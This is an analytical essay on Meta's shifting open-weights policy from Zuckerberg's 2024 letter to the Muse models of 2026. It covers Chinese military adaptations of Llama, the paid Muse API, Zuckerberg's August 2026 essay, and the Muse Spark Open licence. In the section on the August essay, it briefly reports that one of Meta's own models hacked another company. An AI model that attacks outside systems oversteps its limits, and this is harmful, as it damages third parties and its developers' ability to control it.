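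The best reply comes from cybersecurity, where defenders have the advantage of testing their systems before attackers see them and fixing what they find. Meyer (2024), in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, describes a Google system called Big Sleep that found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The developers fixed the flaw before it reached users. Kapoor and colleagues also expected AI to help defenders, but they assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the latest tools and that stronger models would not change the balance between attackers and defenders. Neither assumption is safe for models much more capable than those of early 2024.

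Big Sleep also complicates Zuckerberg's argument, because Google built it without anyone releasing the weights of a frontier model. Defenders need good models, but they can use them through a closed service, whose owner can give them access before everyone else. Open weights help most where a closed service isn't practical, for instance when a hospital can't send its data elsewhere. A critic of Meta interviewed by Chan and Ortutay partly agreed with Zuckerberg, calling shared open systems important for protecting voting and benefits systems from AI-assisted hacking.

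The 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* put open models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. That gap gives companies and governments time to use the closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download anything as good. NTIA had recommended measuring the gap for a similar reason. Zuckerberg wanted to eliminate it, which would leave defenders with more computing power than attackers but no head start.

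Large institutions may themselves be a danger, even if they can keep small attackers in check. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, told Time that authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to hold on to power. He added that AI-assisted attacks threaten countries with weak institutions much more than rich ones. A poor country's government may have less computing power than a foreign criminal group, and then the balance Zuckerberg described favors the criminals.

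### Theft, and what Chinese military researchers did with Llama

Zuckerberg claimed that a leading model can fit on a thumb drive, which is true of Llama 3.1 405B if the drive is large enough. He also thought most technology companies were poorly protected against espionage. Miotti accepted that hostile states could steal advanced models but complained that Zuckerberg's "solution is to just give it to them for free".

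That is a fair objection, because companies could respond to the risk of theft by improving their security. A thief also has to steal each new version, while anyone can download an open model the day it comes out. And many governments and criminal groups are less able to steal models than China's intelligence services. Zuckerberg's stronger point is that if China will get closed models anyway, closing them mostly keeps out small companies and universities. The strength of this argument depends on how likely theft is, and he offered no estimate.

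NTIA also saw a risk that open weights could weaken US restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. The restrictions are meant partly to slow the training of powerful models, and a country that can download a trained model avoids much of the cost of training one. But NTIA noted that groups linked to hostile states had used ChatGPT, a closed product, in hacking operations. OpenAI had taken steps to disrupt them, which it could do partly because it ran the service.

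Evidence of military use of Llama appeared about three months after the letter. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters report published in Dawn, describes a paper by six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of which are part of the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science. The researchers fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model to create ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering military questions.

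*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) gives more examples. Researchers at AVIC, a state aircraft maker, used Llama 2 in a simulation of radar jamming and reported that it raised their measure of success by about 25 to 31 per cent. Researchers at the arms maker NORINCO explored using it to control simulated forces in combat exercises. Police in the city of Yueqing were studying its use for summarising incidents and deciding which to answer first.

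It is unclear whether any of this helped China's military much. The researchers reported that ChatBIT outperformed Vicuna-13B, another small model derived from Llama and a weak baseline. They fine-tuned ChatBIT on only 100,000 military dialogues, which Pineau, speaking for Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". Reuters could not establish whether anyone was using ChatBIT in practice.

Meta replied that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised, since Llama's terms forbade military applications. It also called the role of "a single, and outdated" model irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in the competition. In a longer version of the statement, which Meyer quotes, Meta added that Chinese companies were releasing open models at least as fast as American ones. Meta's reply is persuasive about ChatBIT, but it doesn't show that giving away a frontier model would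 be harmless. Cheung called the licence restrictions "paper tigers", and the letter's own premise supports that view, because a government willing to steal a model will not be deterred by its terms of use.

A few days later Meta waived its ban on military use for the American government, announcing that defence and security agencies could use Llama. It had been unable to enforce the ban against China's government. Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that the contractor Scale AI was adapting Llama to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, presents the change as a case of stated ethical principles giving way.

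### The forecast of an American lead

Zuckerberg wrote that the US government and its allies could gain a "sustainable first-mover advantage" from an open ecosystem in which leading companies work closely with them. Publishing a model probably would not create this advantage directly, since Chinese developers can download it as soon as American ones can. The advantage would have to come from putting models to use faster, or from other countries building on American technology.

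Clegg developed the second idea, arguing that the world would settle on an open standard for AI, as it had with Linux and Android, whether or not the US took part, and that an American standard would be better than a Chinese one. NTIA had also thought that American open models might draw developing countries away from Chinese ones, though it warned that products built on them might not uphold democratic values. Meta's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) repeats Clegg's case and extends the offer to allied governments.

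When Zuckerberg wrote the letter, the US had a clear lead. NTIA observed that month that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models developed elsewhere. Two years later, China led in open models. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that were better than the best Western ones before one week in October, when Meta released Muse Spark Open and the American company Reflection released Beam. Lambert, who follows open models closely, estimated that these two models cut the gap between the best American and Chinese models roughly in half. Muse Spark Open still ranked behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which Chinese companies had released in July and August.

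The count goes against Zuckerberg's claim that openness is an American advantage. Chinese companies also published their models, and were more successful at it. The strongest models were still American and closed, and came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, by October 2026, Meta itself. The US therefore kept its overall lead with closed models, though Zuckerberg had thought that keeping models closed would endanger that lead.

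Zuckerberg's warning about what might happen if American companies kept their models closed has held up better. The best American labs mostly kept their leading models to themselves, and developers who wanted a top open model had to choose a Chinese one. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by August 2026 he was blaming American restrictions for helping foreign labs. Lambert's count can't show whether the US would have gained a larger lead if OpenAI and Anthropic had released their best models in 2024, because Chinese labs would have learned from those releases too.

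Clegg's narrower argument about standards has held up best. Lambert finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese models of the same size and performance, even though the Chinese models are usually released first. American companies may therefore be able to win back much of this market without matching the best Chinese model, if they keep releasing good open models.

### Which premises favour Meta

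Some of the six premises have support from others with no reason to help Meta. NTIA also used the comparison with search engines, and Miotti agreed that weights are easy to steal but rejected all the conclusions Zuckerberg drew from this. The distinction between accidents and misuse is neutral.

The claim that openness makes models safer is more convenient for Meta. Time pointed out that California's SB 1047 and the ENFORCE Act in Congress, both under debate when the letter appeared, could have limited which models Meta released. After the ChatBIT report, Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited Llama as a reason to pass the ENFORCE Act. Outside scrutiny also moves some of the testing from Meta to other people. Kapoor and colleagues noted that nobody had settled how developers and users of open models should divide responsibility for safety.

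The balance-of-power argument benefits anyone with a lot of computing power, and Meta has more than most governments. The argument about American leadership benefits Meta even more, because Llama was the leading American open model in 2024. A government that wanted an American open standard had good reason to use Llama and leave it unrestricted.

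## What Meta did when circumstances changed in 2025 and 2026

Zuckerberg predicted in the letter that Llama would lead the industry from 2025, but this soon proved wrong. Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 in two sizes, Scout and Maverick, and announced a much larger version, Behemoth, that never came out. It advertised a second-place ranking for Maverick on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. But Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation, and the downloadable version later came 32nd. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes Llama's reception among users and in independent rankings as middling.

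LMArena could test the downloadable version because Meta had released it. Openness therefore brought the outside scrutiny Zuckerberg had promised, though in this case that scrutiny hurt Meta. The weak reception did more damage to his business case, which depended on developers choosing Llama, because developers had good Chinese alternatives in 2025.

Zuckerberg responded by rebuilding Meta's AI group. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for nearly half of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer and head of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

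On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published a note called "Personal Superintelligence". Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, and he wanted everyone to have their own. He still hoped to share the benefits widely, but wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. On an earnings call the same day, he told investors he expected Meta to keep releasing leading open models. But he said some models were becoming too big for most outsiders to run, and he wondered whether releasing those would mainly help competitors.

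The note is consistent with the reservation he expressed to Squali in 2023. His remark about competitors is harder to reconcile with his argument in the letter that giving Llama away would do Meta little harm. Llama 3.1 405B was also too big for most people to run at home, but in 2024 he didn't treat that as a reason to withhold it.

### Muse Spark and the paid API

Meta released Muse Spark, its first model in a year, on 8 April 2026 and kept it closed. It ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It led on some health tests but was weaker at coding. People could use it free in Meta's AI app, and selected partners got early access through an API, which lets a developer's software send requests to a model on Meta's servers. Zuckerberg promised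 that day that the Muse family would include new open models.

In May, Wang said Meta was keeping back Muse Spark's weights because safety concerns made the model unsuitable for open release. This is a serious reason, since Meta keeps far more control over a closed service, but it was also convenient because Meta was about to start charging developers.

Meta began charging on 9 July, when it launched Muse Spark 1.1 with a paid tier for developers, as Hutchinson reported in *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.1* (2026). In early August it added Muse Code, a coding agent that runs on Muse Spark 1.2. Gizchina's *Meta's Muse Code launches at 20x price cut* (2026) lists a standard rate of $1.25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a user sends and $4.25 per million that the model produces, and a "Contributor" rate of $0.10 and $0.20. A programmer who sends nine million tokens in a month and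 receives one million would pay $15.50 at the standard rate and $1.10 at the Contributor rate.

Contributors give Meta their data in exchange for a subsidised service. Tunguz, in *The ads model reimagines AI APIs*, compares this to advertising, where users make the same trade. He notes that large companies' contracts usually forbid suppliers to train on their data, so the offer will probably appeal most to individuals and small firms.

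People who run a downloaded model themselves don't send Meta the user feedback that Zuckerberg valued so highly in February 2024. The API gives Meta revenue and, from contributors, a record of how programmers use its model. The commercial case for keeping a good model closed is therefore stronger than when he wrote the letter.

### The August essay and Muse Glimmer

Zuckerberg returned to the public argument with a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed on 28 July 2026 and a 6,500-word essay, "The Future is for Everyone", on 10 August. He based the essay on three ideas, quoted in Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*: individual empowerment as the source of prosperity, invention as the main purpose of superintelligence, and "balance of power as the foundation of safety". The last idea comes from the letter, but he now put the danger of concentrated power ahead of everything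 else. He told Axios that he worried more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others were discussing.

Zuckerberg therefore argued that delaying American model releases by even a month could endanger the country's lead in AI, since leads may last only weeks. He also planned to give everyone free or affordable access to Meta's AI, and to set the price of computing power by auction for those who pay.

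"Access" here means something different from what it meant in 2024. Someone who uses a free assistant in a Meta app has none of the independence that a downloaded copy of Llama gave developers. If the danger is that one company controls a very powerful system, giving everyone an account with that company doesn't remove the danger. Having comparable assistants from several companies would help, but these already exist, and most use closed models.

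Critics focused on how Meta would benefit. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* counted 23 uses of "balance of power" and none of "advertising", "Facebook" or "Instagram", although advertising had brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter. 404 Media wrote in *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* that the future Zuckerberg imagined would be good primarily for Meta. In *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, Daly, a developer who uses AI every day, called the essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy".

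In *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality*, Roy Austin (2026), formerly Meta's vice president of civil rights, found the essay's tone refreshing at first glance compared with the pessimism of other AI executives. But as his title suggests, he doubted that the essay fitted the facts. It was also poorly timed. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that one of Meta's own models had hacked another company a few days earlier.

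The critics are right that the essay serves Meta's interests, but so did the 2024 letter, and that doesn't settle whether concentrated power is dangerous. A better objection is that Zuckerberg was asking other people to accept a principle that Meta only partly followed, since its best model was closed on the day the essay came out.

Meta did release an open model that day, Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters and can run on a single graphics chip. Meta made it by distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one. Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing models, welcomed it warmly in *Muse Glimmer* (2026) and recommended it for private uses such as analysing documents on one's own machine. Constellation Research thought the model far more interesting than the essay, because many businesses want to keep their data in-house.

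Meta released Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence that is less restrictive than any Llama licence. It doesn't limit how many users a company can have or list forbidden purposes. Meta gave these terms, its most generous, to a small model, which competes least with anything it sells. Developers who had built on Llama had waited sixteen months for another major open model from Meta, and Glimmer isn't part of the Llama family. Meta's developer site lists nothing later than Llama 4.

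### Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open

When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 at the start of September, it would not say whether it planned to open the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). On 12 October it released two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, but kept both closed, so nobody could download them. They run Meta's personal agent app, and *Meta Introduces Muse Wonder AI Model To Enable Advanced Agent Tasks* (Faridi, 2026) links them to Meta's efforts to earn money from subscriptions as well as advertising. They also brought Meta close to the frontier Zuckerberg promised in 2024. Lambert placed them behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, and about level with the best from OpenAI and Google.

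Three days later Meta released Muse Spark Open, a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with open weights. It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion for each token. At one byte per parameter the weights would fill about 816 gigabytes, and Meta ran the model on two linked Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory in total. Meta explained the release in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) by saying "we want everyone to have access to the best models". Muse Wonder, a better model, was available only through Meta.

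Muse Spark Open was easily the best American open model. Riley reported in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (2026) that, in Meta's own tests, it scored 61.8 on a benchmark of agents' work, against 31.1 for a model from Thinking Machines, another American company. Muse Spark Open beat every listed rival, including the Chinese ones, at choosing the right software tools for a task. On one coding test it scored 76.4, behind three Chinese open models, the best of which scored 85.

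Meta had shipped version 1.2 in August, so the open release came about ten weeks after the closed one. In between, Meta gave the model extra safety training, because people who download it can run it without the filters on Meta's own services. Some observers suspected that this training had damaged the model, since it did worse than version 1.3. Lambert thought the training had lowered its score on the Artificial Analysis index by only about one point, and that the model looked weaker mainly because it was based on 1.2.

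### The Muse Model License

Meta released Muse Spark Open under a new licence with what it calls "limited commercial terms". Most of the argument about the licence concerns a $20 million revenue threshold, which published accounts describe differently. According to Riley, companies that sell the model as a hosted service need a separate agreement with Meta if they have passed $20 million in gross revenue over twelve months, while developers who adapt the model or put it in their own software pay nothing. Lambert says the threshold is $20 million a month across a company's entire business and applies to companies that deploy the model.

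The two versions would affect different kinds of companies. A hosting firm with revenue of $100 million a year would need an agreement under Riley's version but not under Lambert's, where the threshold works out to $240 million a year. A supermarket chain with billions in sales that put the model in its shopping app would need one only under Lambert's. Riley's version seems more likely to be right because it fits the purpose Lambert gives for such clauses, which is to get a share of the revenue from companies that resell inference.

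If so, the clause is much better suited than Llama's 700-million-user clause to the aim Zuckerberg gave investors in 2023, which was to get a share of resale revenue. But it also weakens the price competition between hosts that developers could expect with Llama. Seven companies were hosting Muse Spark Open at its release, so hosts still compete, but the larger ones may have to share revenue with Meta, which itself sells access to closed Muse models.

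Other terms are familiar from Llama. Products must carry a "Built with" label. Lambert says almost nobody added one when Meta and the Chinese maker of Kimi asked for it in the past. Users must also accept a list of forbidden uses, which Riley reports includes military work and critical infrastructure. Lambert, who wants American open models to succeed, objected that the restrictions also cover the model's outputs, leaving it unclear whether developers can safely use those outputs to train another model. Zuckerberg had said developers needed to be able to do this. Lambert expected many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations, but he considered the complicated terms an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win developers back.

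Europe's AI Act gives Meta another possible motive for releasing Muse Spark Open, since it exempts some open models from some documentation requirements. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, suggests that the release fits this exemption. But the exemption probably explains little of Meta's decision. It covers only models that are truly open source, and the licence makes it doubtful that this one is. It also excludes any model that regulators consider a systemic risk.

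### What Wang said in October

According to Kitson, Wang explained after the release that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. This is Meta's clearest statement of policy on the subject, and it differs a good deal from the letter, in which Zuckerberg presented releasing a frontier model as the path that Meta and the industry should follow. Security could justify the policy on principle, but "performance" is vaguer. It may mean that the largest models work best on Meta's own systems, or that Meta doesn't want to give competitors its best work.

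Wang also expected people to start small on the open model and then scale up. If scaling up means moving to Meta's paid models, Muse Spark Open is partly a free sample. That would be a new commercial reason for openness, because in 2024 Meta had no larger model to sell to Llama users.

He expected open models to dominate the industry and wanted their development to be centred in the United States. He thought developers in China would use Muse Spark Open too, and welcomed this. Clegg had made a similar argument about American standards in 2024, though he was thinking mainly of other countries.

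### Which of the letter's premises still held

By July 2026 Meta was selling access to its models, so Zuckerberg's premise that it does not was no longer true. He had told Squali in 2023 that a company selling access would undermine itself by giving the model away, and Meta now faces that conflict. It has reduced the conflict by opening an older version, keeping the newest ones closed and requiring some hosts to make a deal. Meta's income from selling access is probably still tiny compared with its advertising revenue, so the conflict may not be severe yet.

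Zuckerberg's premise that no lead lasts long has held up much better. Meta went from the disappointing Llama 4 to near the frontier in eighteen months, and in the August essay he still described leads that might last only weeks. But he had used this premise to argue that Meta could release its best model without losing much, and Meta no longer acts on that conclusion. The premise better supports what Meta does now, which is to sell a model while it is new and release it once competitors have caught up.

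Meta has kept only part of the claim that openness is safer. Its October announcement still credited open releases with advancing safety research, but acknowledged that open weights need special consideration and advised developers to add their own safeguards. Meta said that Muse Spark Open had met the thresholds in its safety framework, but it published the weights before the full evaluation report, so any fault outsiders found in the report would come too late to stop the release. Zuckerberg had treated openness as a source of safety in 2024, but by 2026 Meta was treating it as a risk that each model had to be safe enough to justify.

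### A careful principle or a market strategy

A defender of Meta could reasonably say that Zuckerberg never promised to release everything. He warned in 2023 that some models might be too dangerous to release, repeated the warning in July 2025, and kept his April 2026 promise to release open Muse models. Meta spent time making Muse Spark safer before opening it. Meta also didn't stop releasing large models once it had an API to sell, though many people expected after April that it would.

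The less flattering account is that Meta was most open when it was behind and had nothing to sell. It closed its models when it began charging for them, and released large open models again when Chinese companies dominated that market and Meta could win developers back with an older Muse model at little loss to itself. Unlike caution, this account explains the revenue threshold in the licence, Zuckerberg's worry about helping competitors, and Wang's hope that users would scale up. It also fits Habibi's finding about models with a large lead.

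The market explanation accounts for more of the details, but most of Meta's large decisions also fit the safety explanation. Muse Spark Open was behind the best Chinese open models, so releasing it added little danger and gave away little advantage. Muse Wonder was near the frontier, where the possible harm and the possible revenue are both greatest. A decision where safety and profit favored different choices would be better evidence. For example, keeping Muse Wonder closed long after equally capable open models were available elsewhere would count against the safety explanation, while opening a safe model that still earned a lot of money would count against the commercial one.
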